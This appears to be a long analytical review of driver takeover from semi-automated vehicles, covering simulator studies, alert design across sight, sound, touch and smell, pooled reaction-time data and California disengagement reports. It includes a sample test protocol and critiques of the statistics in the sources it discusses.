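Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, gave each driver a single failure and compared their response with their own manual driving. Four of the 40 people recruited dropped out with motion sickness. The results cover the remaining 36, with 12 in each of three age groups, half of them women.

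Participants sat in a full-size BMW in front of a wide projection wall. They first drove manually for about five minutes, ending with an S-shaped bend. Then the car drove itself for up to 30 minutes. The researchers had told them to watch the road and said that the automation might fail, in which case they should stay in their lane. The automation failed just before an identical bend, at 55 or 65 miles per hour. The car stopped steering and carried straight on while a male voice repeated "Danger! Take back control" and an icon lit up on the central screen.

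All the drivers steered first, most often after about 1.3 seconds. They most often first used the accelerator after 4.3 seconds and the brake after 5.1 seconds. After steering, 78% of the drivers accelerated before they braked, and about a third of those later remembered braking instead. Half of the drivers said they hadn't seen the icon, according to *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019), a summary from the study's publisher, the Mineta Transportation Institute.

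Favaro and colleagues measured drift as the greatest distance between the middle of the car and the middle of the lane in the first 150 metres of the bend:

| Drift | Manual driving | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 m | 1.45 m |
| Median | 0.54 m | 1.17 m |
| Largest | 1.20 m | 3.94 m |

The car crossed the lane marking once it had drifted 0.85 metres. After the failure, 25 of the 36 drivers left their lane, and 24 of those 25 believed they had stayed in it. Researchers relying only on a questionnaire would have concluded that nearly all the drivers stayed in their lane.

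Without the manual drive, a reader could blame the drift on the simulator's steering or on the bend. The comparison isn't perfect, because the manual drive always came first and the researchers had asked participants to keep to about 60 miles per hour. The speed difference probably makes the drivers who faced the failure at 55 look better and those who faced it at 65 look worse. Eight people drifted less overall after the failure than in their manual drive, and all eight were in the 55 group.

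Average drift was 0.91 metres at 55 miles per hour and 1.99 at 65. The journal version, *Quality of control takeover following disengagements in semi-automated vehicles*, by Favaro, Seewald and colleagues, gives the increase as more than 116%. Geometry explains part of the increase, because a car that carries straight on into a bend drifts by roughly the square of the distance it has travelled, divided by twice the bend's radius. With the same response time, drift at 65 would be about 1.4 times the drift at 55, or about 1.7 times if the bend tightens gradually. The measured ratio was 2.2, so the drivers at 65 probably also steered later or less accurately.

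Favaro and colleagues suggest that automated cars that rely on a driver as backup may need a lower speed limit. Their results support this for a car that stops steering at the start of a bend, but not for a Level 3 car that stays in its lane while the driver gets ready to take over.

The study is too small to rule out an effect of age. Favaro and colleagues found no significant effect of age on maximum drift and concluded that their results don't support an age limit for drivers. But with 12 people in each group, the test could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.1 standard deviations. Nausea may also have affected the results, since 31% of participants said it had affected their driving.

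### A sample protocol

The protocol below is for a hypothetical Level 3 motorway system that gives drivers ten seconds to take over. It tests whether at least 95% of drivers respond in time. If no more than two of 124 participants fail to do so, the results support that claim at 95% confidence. Since a tenth of the San José participants dropped out, the researchers should recruit about 140.

Participants will be on guard if the consent form mentions an emergency. Researchers can instead write, truthfully, that the drive may include ordinary and sudden traffic events and that they will explain the full purpose afterwards. An ethics committee should approve this wording. Participants also need to know in advance that they may feel sick and can stop at any time without losing their payment.

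| Element | What the researchers do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Publish the question, thresholds and exclusion rules before testing | Choosing rules that suit the results |
| Participants | Test 124 licensed drivers who match the car's likely buyers in age and sex | A pass that rests on too few people or on unusually quick ones |
| Safety | Use a simulator, screen for health problems, keep a stop button within reach, and check that people are fit to travel home | Injury on the road, and people continuing while unwell |
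| Instructions | Read out the owner's manual's wording on takeovers, and don't ask for speed | Responses faster than customers would give |
| Practice | Allow ten minutes of manual driving and of switching the automation on and off | Delays caused by unfamiliar controls |
| Baseline | Record manual driving on the same road, before the test for half of the participants and after it for the rest | Blaming the takeover for the simulator's steering, or for the order of the drives |
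| Comparison group | Have 40 other people meet the same hazard while driving manually | Mistaking a hard hazard for a takeover problem |
| Automated drive | Sound the alert at a random moment between 15 and 30 minutes | Guessing the moment, and testing people who have only just stopped driving |
| Secondary task | Show a video and ask questions about it afterwards | Participants who secretly watch the road |
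| Failure | Hide a stationary lorry behind a bend until the alert, with the same gap in the next lane each time | Responses to the hazard before the alert, and differences in difficulty |
| Time budget | Give ten seconds at 100 km/h, with the car steering as the real one would | Results that apply only to a different system |
| Alert | Use the production alert, and log when it reaches the driver | Timing errors, and an alert that customers will never hear |
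| Repetitions | Stage one takeover per person | Practice effects |
| Outcomes | Keep the raw signals and video, and count collisions and missing responses as failures | A good average that hides the drivers who failed |
| Debriefing | Explain the purpose, and let participants withdraw their data | Use of data from people who object once they know the purpose |

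## Choosing and comparing visual, audible and tactile alerts

A takeover request can be a light or message, a sound, or a vibration. It has to get the driver's attention, and it may also tell the driver what is wrong or what to do. An alert can do one of these well and the other badly. A loud chime makes most people look up, but it doesn't tell them that a lorry is in the left lane. A driver who is looking at a phone won't see a dashboard arrow pointing to the safe lane.

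### How each channel fails

A visual alert can carry detail, such as text or a picture of the hazard, and it stays in place for a second look. But the driver has to be looking roughly towards it, and half of the drivers in the San José State study missed a warning icon on the central screen. A head-up display, which projects the message onto the windscreen, lets the driver see the message and the road together, but it doesn't help a driver who is looking down at a phone.

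An audible alert reaches drivers whichever way they are facing, but loud music, an open window or a phone call can mask it, and some drivers can't hear it at all. Chu and colleagues cite a study of 65,533 heavy-vehicle drivers, of whom 26.8% had some hearing loss.

Vibration doesn't compete with a film or a conversation, but it needs contact with the body. *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey's 2021 doctoral thesis at Rice University, lists experiments that put vibrating units in seats, seatbelts, steering wheels and accelerator pedals, and on wrists and arms. The wheel and pedals are poor places for a Level 3 takeover request, because the driver's hands and feet may be off them. The seat is better, though some of Chu and colleagues' participants had trouble feeling the vibration, and the same setting seemed strong to some and weak to others.

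### Setting up a fair comparison

Researchers can conclude that the alert caused a difference in response only if nothing else differs. They need to test every alert with the same hazard, traffic and time budget, and randomize the order of the alerts to even out the effect of practice.

Noticeability is harder to equalise. A piercing alarm will probably get better results than a faint seat vibration, but that is little evidence about sound and touch in general. Researchers can run a short preliminary test in which people do the secondary task and press a button whenever they notice a signal. They adjust the brightness, loudness and vibration strength until people notice each signal equally often. A carmaker choosing between two finished alerts can skip this step, because the difference in noticeability is part of what it wants to measure.

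Combined alerts raise a similar problem. A light and a vibration together are a stronger signal than either alone, so drivers might respond faster because of the extra strength rather than because the alert uses two senses. Also testing a brighter light alone and a stronger vibration alone would help distinguish these explanations.

Researchers can measure what an alert adds by including a condition without one. This condition should be tested in a simulator or on a test track, not in real traffic. The hazard has to come into view when the alert would have started, so that timing begins at the same point in every condition.

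Differences between alerts are often small compared with differences between people. A test in which everyone tries both alerts needs nearly 90 people to detect a difference of 0.3 seconds, by the same calculation that gave 32 people for a half-second difference.

### How much any alert helps

The benefit of an alert depends on what the driver would have noticed without it:

- Time saved by an alert = time to notice the hazard unaided − time to notice the alert

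The average effect of having an alert depends on how visible the hazards were in the experiments being averaged. Suppose a driver notices a chime in 0.4 seconds. If the driver is watching the road and would have seen the brake lights ahead in 0.5 seconds, the chime saves 0.1 seconds. If the driver is reading and wouldn't have looked up for five seconds, it saves 4.6 seconds. If the problem is a sensor fault that nobody can see, the driver might not have responded at all without the chime, so the benefit can't be measured in seconds.

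Averages taken across different experiments can be misleading about the effect of an alert, as Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis shows. In experiments that tested drivers both with and without a takeover request, the request shortened the response by 0.58 seconds on average. But across all the experiments, the average takeover time was longer with a request (2.75 seconds) than without one (2.40 seconds). Experiments without a request tended to involve Level 2 automation, where participants were already supposed to be watching the road.

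A newer analysis gives a much larger effect. According to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis pooled 51 studies of takeovers at Levels 2 and 3. They used meta-regression, which fits one equation to the average results of many experiments, using features of each experiment as predictors. In their model, takeover times were 64.7% shorter with alerts and 14.8% shorter with head-up displays. In *Safety Assessment and Behaviour Modelling of Take-Over Dynamics in Automated Driving*, Sekadakis gives the reductions as 4.08 seconds for the alert and 0.93 seconds for the head-up display.

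Dividing the seconds by the percentages gives a typical takeover time of about 6.3 seconds in the model, more than twice the 2.72-second average in Zhang and colleagues' data. The 4.08-second saving can't apply to an urgent takeover that normally takes two or three seconds, because the driver would have to respond before the alert.

The model also calls for caution because it links urgent requests to takeover times 2.3 seconds longer, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations. Such a reversal can arise when experiments differ in many ways at once and the equation can't separate the effects of those differences. The meaning of the largest effect, 4.08 seconds, is also unclear. The published paper attributes it to takeover request alerts, but Sekadakis labels the term "Driver Alert" in the equation and lists "driver alertness" among the factors in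 the text. If the term records how alert the drivers were, the 4.08 seconds is not an effect of takeover alerts.

The figure for head-up displays is more plausible, since a driver who doesn't have to look down at the dashboard saves an eye movement and may see the hazard sooner. Still, nearly a second is a lot for that, and experiments with head-up displays may also have differed in other ways. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) compared head-up and head-down displays directly in two user studies, at several time budgets, while participants typed text or searched for items on a screen. It recommends head-up displays and longer time budgets for takeovers that involve no hazard.

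### One channel, two or three

Yoon, Kim and Ji (2019), in *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions*, tested all seven combinations of the three channels in a driving simulator. Participants did nothing else, talked on the phone, used a smartphone or watched a video before the request. Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times for two of these tasks:

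| Alert | Phone conversation | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

On average, drivers responded about 0.3 seconds faster to alerts on two channels than on one in both tasks. A car at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres in that time. Adding a third channel made almost no difference to the average. Drivers responded about 0.2 seconds faster to sound than to the visual alert, far less than the 1.4 seconds that Zhang and colleagues estimated from a handful of experiments. Individual times varied much more than the averages did, with standard deviations of 0.8 to 1.35 seconds.

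Some participants who received only a visual alert while talking on the phone or using a smartphone didn't take over at all. These failures matter more than the average takeover times. Such averages usually leave out people who never took over, and if this one did, the visual alert was worse than the average of 2.56 seconds suggests.

A third channel may be worth having even if it doesn't make the average driver respond faster. If drivers notice a light 70% of the time, a chime 90% of the time and a vibration 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, they would miss both the light and the chime 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1), but all three only 0.3% of the time. An experiment would need hundreds of takeovers to detect that improvement. Real misses aren't fully independent, because a driver who is asleep may miss everything. The evidence about speed is also mixed. Chu and colleagues cite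 another comparison of all seven combinations, in which the three channels together produced the fastest responses.

Chu and colleagues tested whether two alert channels still work better than one when the driver can't hear. In a simulator, they compared a visual alert, a seat vibration and both together. The 40 participants were aged 18 to 44 and came from a university's research pool, and none reported hearing loss. Half wore earplugs under noise-cancelling headphones that played white noise. Each participant had 18 takeovers at roadworks.

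| Alert | First steering movement or brake press | Steering past 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Vibration | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Both | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

Drivers again reacted faster to the combined alert, which this time included no sound. Carmakers can therefore help deaf drivers and drivers playing loud music by pairing a visual alert with a vibration.

The participants with blocked hearing did not respond significantly more slowly than the others, but that isn't evidence that deaf drivers respond equally well. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. No alert used sound, so the headphones didn't block anything participants needed for the takeover. People who have been deaf for years may also scan the road differently from someone who has worn earplugs for an hour.

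### What the alert should tell the driver

Chu and colleagues also varied the alert's message. The plain alert was a red circle, a vibration across the middle of the seat, or both. The instructional alert showed a green arrow towards the safer lane, and the informative alert showed a car approaching from behind on one side. The vibrations for these two alerts moved across or up the seat to give the same message as the images.

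Participants responded fastest to the plain alert, taking 1.45 seconds, compared with 1.58 for the information and 1.61 for the instruction. But they manoeuvred most violently when the plain alert used both channels. Their peak acceleration then averaged 9.1 metres per second squared, close to the limit of a car's grip on a dry road, compared with 7.6 for the informative version. Knowing where the other car was may have helped them plan.

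The extra meaning may not be the only reason for the slower responses. A red circle resembles warnings that drivers already know, while the other symbols were new. The arrow was also green, which people usually associate with safety. A fairer test would use the same colour for every symbol and give participants longer to learn the symbols.

Vibration worked especially poorly for instructions. When the instruction came through the seat alone, participants took 2.94 seconds to steer, the slowest result in the experiment. Pandey cites a study in which drivers responded faster to a fixed vibration than to a moving one. Drivers need a moment to tell which way a moving pattern is going, and then have to remember what it means.

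Pandey measured how well people remember vibration patterns. Fourteen students trained for ten minutes on seven patterns, then identified them on an armband while playing a phone game. They got 74% right with one version of the armband and 80% with the other. Dropping the two most confusing patterns raised the scores to 83% and 86%, so the students still misread about one pattern in six or seven. That error rate may be tolerable for a hint about the road ahead, but it is far too high for an instruction to steer left.

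*Multimodal Displays for Take-over in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2019) added three kinds of sound to a text message while participants played a game. Speech and earcons (short tones with an assigned meaning) gave the best performance and acceptance. Spearcons, which are spoken phrases sped up until they hardly sound like speech, ranked last.

A richer alert can work well and still lengthen takeover time, so choosing an alert by takeover time alone can mean rejecting a useful one. Sekadakis tested an interface that combined visual, audible and vibrating cues and adapted its feedback to the driver. Compared with drivers using a basic interface, drivers using this one recognised the takeover request sooner and had fewer close approaches to other vehicles, but took longer to complete the takeover.

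### Warnings in stages

When a takeover is predictable, the car can give a mild warning first and the takeover request later. Holländer and Pfleging studied this in *Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions*, using takeovers that the system could schedule. During the automated drive, a countdown or a moving bar appeared on the central display or the participant's smartphone. A sound and a warning in the head-up display then requested the takeover. A countdown suits the end of a motorway, which the car can find on a map, but not a sudden sensor fault.

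An escalating alert grows stronger only if the driver doesn't respond. For example, a car with a ten-second time budget might start with an icon and a soft chime, add a seat vibration and a voice after three seconds, and begin braking after six. This spares attentive drivers the stronger alerts, but a driver who misses the icon and chime has only seven seconds left to take over when the vibration and voice begin.

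Researchers comparing staged and single alerts must specify which stage they measure reaction time from. A driver who starts preparing at the first warning will seem to react quickly if timing starts at the second. For a fair comparison, the control group should receive a single full alert when the staged group receives its first warning, so that both groups have the same total notice.

*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult it is to compare alerts. The experiment combined a beep with the scent of peppermint. Eighteen participants were each meant to drive three times in a simulator, with 20 minutes of monotonous automation before each takeover. The first arrangement used the beep alone. In the other two, a screen told the experimenter to release the scent either at the same moment as the beep or three seconds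 earlier. Equipment faults left only 33 of the 54 planned takeovers, and only two people completed all three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Average takeover time after the beep | Collisions | Participants who reported smelling the scent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beep alone | 3.78 s (9 takeovers) | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Scent with the beep | 3.18 s (11 takeovers) | 7 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Scent three seconds earlier | 2.12 s (6 takeovers) | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

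Only two of the eight participants who should have received the early scent remembered smelling it, although that arrangement appears to have the best results. Their average response time was 5.12 seconds when measured from the instruction to release the scent, rather than 2.12 seconds. One more collision would have raised their collision rate to 50%, the same as with the beep alone. Each arrangement also had its own driving scenario, which could explain any difference between them. Wang, Luo and colleagues treat the results as exploratory and don't claim that any arrangement is safer.

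Smell is probably a poor choice for an urgent takeover request. In a pilot test, people noticed the scent about three seconds after the experimenter pressed the spray, which is nearly half of a seven-second time budget. The scent also lingers, so the researchers had to ventilate for at least five minutes before the next drive. Smell may be more useful for rousing a sleepy driver well before a takeover. Wang, Luo and colleagues cite a 60-person study that paired peppermint with sound and vibration to wake drivers from light sleep.

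Pandey's main experiment gave drivers even earlier information. The thesis appeared in an online archive in 2026, but the experiment dates from the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, 134 students played the phone game while a simulated Level 4 car drove. For half of them, the armband announced each of five events, such as a traffic jam or an animal on the road, 25 seconds ahead. These students identified an average of 4.33 of the five events, compared with 3.25 for the others, and the two groups' game scores did not differ significantly.

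They also looked up far less often, an average of 36 times compared with 134. Pandey presents this as a benefit, because the vibrations kept people informed without interrupting the game. Looking up less could be dangerous in a car that sometimes needs its driver, since a person who relies on the armband may miss a hazard that it doesn't announce. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody had to take over and the steering wheel wasn't connected. Students could also name an event from the vibration alone, without understanding the traffic around them.

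### False alarms and annoyance

A more sensitive system warns earlier but gives more false warnings. Suppose a car needs its driver once every 50 hours and also issues a false request every 10 hours. In 50 hours the driver receives six requests, and only one is real. If engineers make the system more sensitive and the false requests double, only one request in eleven is real. The driver learns to check the road before taking over, or to ignore the request.

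Staged warnings can reduce this problem. The system can issue a mild first warning when the need for a takeover is uncertain and save the full request for when the need is clear. A false first warning requires only a glance from the driver. But if first warnings are nearly always false, drivers will stop preparing to take over when they get one.

Chu and colleagues point out that every request in their experiment was genuine, whereas real systems produce false and missed alarms. A test could measure the effect of false alarms by giving one group only genuine requests over several drives and another group a mix of genuine and false ones. Both groups would then face the same real hazard, and the researchers would compare how many people in each responded in time.

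Annoyance matters for safety because drivers may switch off alerts they dislike. Pandey cites research in which people found warnings that used more channels more urgent and, to a lesser extent, more annoying. In another study Pandey cites, drivers found seat vibrations less annoying than sounds, and they trusted warnings that intensified with the danger more than single-level warnings. In the peppermint experiment, the beep scored 4.08 for annoyance on a seven-point scale when used alone and 3.09 when combined with the scent, but the ratings varied too much for a firm ranking.

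An unpleasant alert is acceptable if a driver receives it once a month, but not several times an hour. Researchers should therefore ask drivers how annoying an alert is after days or weeks of use at a realistic rate, and record how many turn it down or off. Ratings from a single simulator session can't show whether drivers will leave the alert on.

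## Interpreting reaction times from simulators and from the road

Simulator experiments mostly give average takeover times of two to three seconds, while test drivers on California roads averaged less than one second. Both figures depend on who was driving, how the response was timed and whether the driver had any reason to hurry, so neither is a fixed human limit.

### What the 2.72-second average describes

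The usual simulator figure for takeover time, 2.72 seconds, comes from Zhang and colleagues, who pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Each experiment contributed an average takeover time for each of its conditions, such as reading or watching the road. The 2.72 seconds is the mean of these 520 averages, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Each of the 520 values that Liang and colleagues call "takeover cases" in their review summarises a group of drivers, so the range of these values is not the range of individual reaction times. In the experiment with the slowest average, 19.79 seconds, the standard deviation between drivers was 9.3 seconds, so some drivers must have taken far longer than the average.

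The 520 average reaction times have a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and adding 1.645 standard deviations to their mean gives 5.1 seconds. About 95% of experimental conditions would have an average below that figure. An engineer who assumes that 95% of drivers respond within 5.1 seconds could set too short a time budget, because many drivers take longer than the average for their condition.

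The engineer needs to know how much reaction times vary between drivers in conditions like those in the car. Zhang and colleagues found that this variation increases with the average reaction time, with a correlation of 0.82. Drivers react faster on average in urgent tests, so the variation measured there is likely to be smaller than in a relaxed takeover.

The average also depends on which situations researchers stage. About 60% of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues could classify were highly urgent, meaning that a collision was at most eight seconds away or participants had to react as fast as possible. Reaction times averaged 2.25 seconds in these conditions, compared with 3.03 for medium urgency and 3.95 for low urgency. If there had been equal numbers of each, the overall average would have been about 3.1 seconds.

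### The effects of urgency, phones, practice and sound

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effects of conditions in three ways. First, they compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives the best evidence of cause because little else changes, but each comparison uses only 4 to 17 experiments. Second, they compared averages across all the experiments, which uses more data but can confuse the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Third, they fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates several effects at once and allows for some experiments producing faster or slower times than others.

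The table shows how much each change lengthened (+) or shortened (−) the average takeover time. The model's figures apply to an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible alert and a visual task, for which it predicts 2.15 seconds.

| Change | Within experiments | Across experiments | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget (within experiments) or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.70 s | +1.28 s |
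| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +1.07 s | +0.56 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | – | – |
| Audible alert instead of visual only or none | −1.41 s | +0.47 s | −0.51 s |
| Having to allow for other traffic | +0.49 s | +0.26 s | +0.43 s |

Across methods, drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding something. A driver with a phone in one hand has to put it down before steering properly, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms takes longer than noticing and understanding the alert. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices in cars where they may have to take over urgently.

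The methods give different results for audible alerts, probably because these alerts were more common in experiments with Level 3 cars, where participants were less likely to be watching the road. The comparisons within experiments and the model largely avoid this problem, and both show a benefit from audible alerts.

Of the 129 experiments, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, so many of the times come from people who had just practised. Owners may go months between takeovers, and without recent practice, an owner's first takeover is likely to be slower than the pooled average for the same conditions.

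The model's effects multiply, so they can be written as factors to apply to the 2.15-second baseline:

- Device in hand: × 1.26
- No audible alert: × 1.24
- Other traffic to allow for: × 1.20
- Medium urgency: × 1.28
- Low urgency: × 1.59
- Level 2 instead of Level 3: × 0.75
- No visual task: × 0.91

For a driver holding a phone in traffic, with an audible alert and medium urgency, the model predicts 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.28, or about 4.2 seconds.

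Much of the difference between experiments remains unexplained. Given the model's estimate of that variation, about two thirds of experiments under the baseline conditions would average between 1.5 and 3.1 seconds. Differences in speed, alert loudness or fatigue could account for some of the variation. A carmaker therefore can't use the 2.15-second prediction as a substitute for testing its own system.

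### What research from 2025 and 2026 changes

Newer research mostly supports these results. In a 2026 review, Liang and colleagues also found that drivers respond faster in urgent situations and differ widely from one another. In a 2026 experiment by Chu and colleagues, participants each took over 18 times, and their average takeover times with the alerts were 2.1 to 2.6 seconds, close to the pooled average.

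Zhang and colleagues' result on urgency is more convincing than the opposite result from Sekadakis and Yannis's pooled model because it also appears within individual experiments where researchers changed only the time budget.

The effect of mental workload is less clear. Liang and colleagues write that mentally demanding tasks tend to slow drivers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect. An experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate suggests that phone conversations, at least, have a small effect. Across six combinations of age group and traffic, drivers talking on the phone took an average of 0.15 seconds longer to respond, and in one combination they responded faster.

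Age may matter more when a takeover is not urgent. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Liang and colleagues cite one experiment with urgent takeovers that found no significant difference between older and younger drivers, and another with non-urgent takeovers in which older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Urgency could explain why the results differ, but participants in the second experiment were also reading, so these two experiments can't show whether it does.

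### Test drivers on Californian roads

California's early disengagement reports are the main public source of takeover times from real roads. Dixit and colleagues used the first reports, which covered September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times:

| Company | System failures timed | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 s | 0.53 s |
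| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 s | 0.90 s |

Dixit and colleagues describe the distribution of reaction times as stable across Google and Mercedes-Benz. The averages are nearly identical, but the standard deviations differ, which matters for safety. If both sets of times follow a lognormal distribution, about one response in twenty took longer than 1.8 seconds at Google and 2.4 seconds at Mercedes-Benz.

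Only 13 of the 652 failures happened on highways or motorways, where the average reaction time was 1.00 second. Dixit and colleagues found no significant difference from city streets, but 13 events are too few to rule one out.

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* cites three analyses of the California reports that found average reaction times between 0.83 and 0.87 seconds. All three draw on the same reporting system, so they don't independently confirm one another. One compared its result with average brake reaction times of 1.13 seconds for car drivers and 0.60 seconds for motorcyclists.

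Average reaction times varied more across a wider set of companies. In *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, three of the researchers from the San José State simulator study, analysed reports from 2014 to 2017. Their 1,143 cases came from four manufacturers, whose average reaction times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues.

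The overall average of 1.14 seconds that Liang and colleagues calculated doesn't show how much the four manufacturers' averages varied. Given the fastest and slowest averages, weighting all four equally would give at least 1.40 seconds, so the calculation must give more weight to manufacturers with more cases. The slowest manufacturer can have supplied at most about 14% of the cases. Its average was longer than the 2.72 seconds from the simulator experiments, so test drivers on real roads don't always have fast recorded times.

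### Whether trust slowed the drivers

Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose slightly as each company accumulated automated miles (the correlation was 0.161 for Google and 0.122 for Mercedes-Benz). They attribute the increase to trust, suggesting that drivers relaxed as the technology improved and they grew comfortable with it.

The effect of accumulated mileage is small. Based on the squared correlations, mileage accounts for 2.6% of the variation in Google's reaction times and 1.5% in Mercedes-Benz's. At both companies, an increase of one standard deviation in mileage was associated with a response about 0.1 seconds slower.

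Nor did the researchers measure trust. They used the company's total mileage, which rises every month regardless of what any one driver has experienced. Anything else that changed during those 15 months could produce the same correlation:

| Possible cause | Why responses would slow | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Drivers watch less closely | A driver's ratings of trust rise before their responses slow |
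| Rarer failures | Drivers are less practised and less ready | Responses slow with the time since a driver's last failure |
| Less urgent failures | Drivers have less need to hurry | Responses to equally urgent failures don't slow |
| New drivers | Recruits respond more slowly | Experienced drivers' times stay the same |
| A change in alerts or timing | The measured interval becomes longer | Times jump on the date of the change |

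Rarer failures are at least as plausible an explanation for the drift in reaction times as growing trust. Google's disengagements averaged about 1.1 per 1,000 miles over the whole period but fell to about 0.18 by the end. In the simulator experiments, people responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request and a full second faster on their second takeover. If rarer failures left drivers slightly less ready, that could explain a drift of 0.1 seconds, even if they trusted the car no more than before.

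The statistical tests also probably overstate the evidence. They treat every failure as independent, although many may involve the same driver, and a few very slow responses late in the period could raise the correlation.

Later data didn't settle the question. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi report correlations of −0.071 for Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving project, and 0.298 for Mercedes-Benz, apparently from their own test of trust and experience. Neither was statistically significant, but with only 23 and 15 data points, both are compatible with no effect or with one as weak as Dixit and colleagues found.

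### Whether failures made drivers take over more

Dixit and colleagues also use trust to explain the link between automatic and manual disengagement rates. The correlation was 0.73 for monthly rates and 0.82 for cumulative ones, but the higher figure isn't stronger evidence, because a cumulative rate includes all the earlier months and so changes slowly. Two slowly changing series can correlate closely even when neither affects the other.

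Most of the correlation could come from differences between companies, since Mercedes-Benz had about 980 disengagements per 1,000 miles, roughly 900 times Google's rate.

Google's count of 69 manual disengagements was also a poor measure of trust. Google reported a manual disengagement only when safety required the driver to take control, so the count left out needless takeovers by nervous drivers, which distrust should make more frequent.

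A better test would follow individual drivers, because monthly company totals can't show how each driver's behavior changes after a failure. If failures reduce trust, a driver should take over more often in the days after experiencing one, on the same roads and with the same software. Colleagues who didn't experience the failure should change less.

Later data fit the trust explanation poorly. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises an analysis of reports up to 2019, which found that automatic disengagements had fallen while the rate of manual ones remained high. The analysis attributes this to a continuing lack of trust. But if automatic failures were the main cause of distrust, manual takeovers should have fallen as well. Trust has been used to explain both why the two rates moved together and why they later separated, so the explanation needs support from a direct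 measure of trust.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that disengagement rates may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system hasn't changed. It says a testing programme must assess and account for the effect of drivers' experience. A company could do this by having new and experienced drivers cover the same routes with the same software.

### Why California stopped collecting response times

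California's first testing rules, in force from September 2014, required companies to report how long test drivers took to respond to a technology failure, measured from the system's alert until the driver "assumed manual control". The rules didn't specify whether this meant touching the wheel, pressing a button or steering.

In October 2017 the California DMV proposed dropping the requirement because the time "may be difficult to measure" when the driver initiates the disengagement (*Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, 2017). It confirmed the deletion in its final statement. The amended rules took effect on 1 April 2018, according to the history note in a neighbouring section, *Cal. Code Regs. Tit. 13, § 227.48*.

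The DMV's reason is sound for takeovers the driver initiates, because there is no alert from which to start timing. It doesn't apply when the car alerts the driver, which was the case the old wording described. The DMV could have kept the requirement for those events and defined the driver's response more precisely. Even in 2022, when test drivers initiated most disengagements, up to about 900 others might have had a usable starting point for timing.

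Because the requirement ended, the Californian reaction times come only from test drivers and prototypes from 2014 to 2017. They can't show how quickly drivers in today's test fleets respond.

### Why test drivers have shorter times

Liang and colleagues interpret the gap between the Californian and pooled averages as a difference between real cars and simulators. Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that the simulator isn't the main reason. Average times were 2.67 seconds in basic simulators, 2.84 in better ones, and 2.57 in the group that combined moving simulators and real cars. But only five of the experiments used real cars, so real danger could still have a modest effect.

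Alertness and urgency probably explain much more. Google's test drivers had to watch the road, and the car used distinct sounds and visual signals to tell them to take over immediately, according to Automotive Fleet. The closest match in Zhang and colleagues' model is an urgent Level 2 takeover with an audible alert and no visual task, for which the model predicts 1.5 seconds, or 1.8 if the driver has to allow for other traffic. The 1.5-second prediction would account for more than half of the gap between 2.72 and 0.83 seconds, even without considering training or the way companies timed the response.

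The San José State study is consistent with this. Its ordinary drivers, who had been told to watch the road, most often began steering after about 1.3 seconds.

Training and practice could explain part of the remaining gap. Dixit and colleagues report that Google's drivers had to prove their skills in difficult conditions, including simulated rain, before testing on the road. The drivers also had many more chances to practise taking over than someone who visits a laboratory once.

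The choice of endpoint could account for the rest. A company that stopped the clock at a button press or the first touch of the wheel could record a time several tenths of a second shorter than a laboratory would for the same takeover.

Missing reaction times make the average from the road less certain. Consumer Watchdog reported that Google attributed 272 of its 341 disengagements to technology failures, but Dixit and colleagues had only 165 reaction times. If the categories match, 107 failures have no reaction time. Google's own average of 0.84 seconds covered only "measurable events". If the missing responses had averaged 2 seconds, the average for all 272 would have been about 1.3 seconds.

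Other companies reported only that a response took less than one second. Dixit and colleagues left these reports out because an exact average requires exact times, and entering each one as a full second would make the drivers look too slow. The reports can still help describe the median, which must be less than one second if more than half of all responses were.

Because of these differences, the appropriate reaction time depends on the driver. The Californian average of 0.83 seconds is a reasonable starting point for a trained driver who is watching the road and waiting for an alert. Dixit and colleagues expected owners to be slower, citing research in which people took about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own cars than in test vehicles. Adding that difference gives about 1.1 seconds, which might describe an attentive owner but not a Level 3 user who is holding a phone.

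### How fast drivers can respond and how fast they choose to

A slow takeover doesn't always mean that the driver was unable to respond faster. Takeover time has two parts:

- Takeover time = time the driver needs + extra time the driver chooses to take

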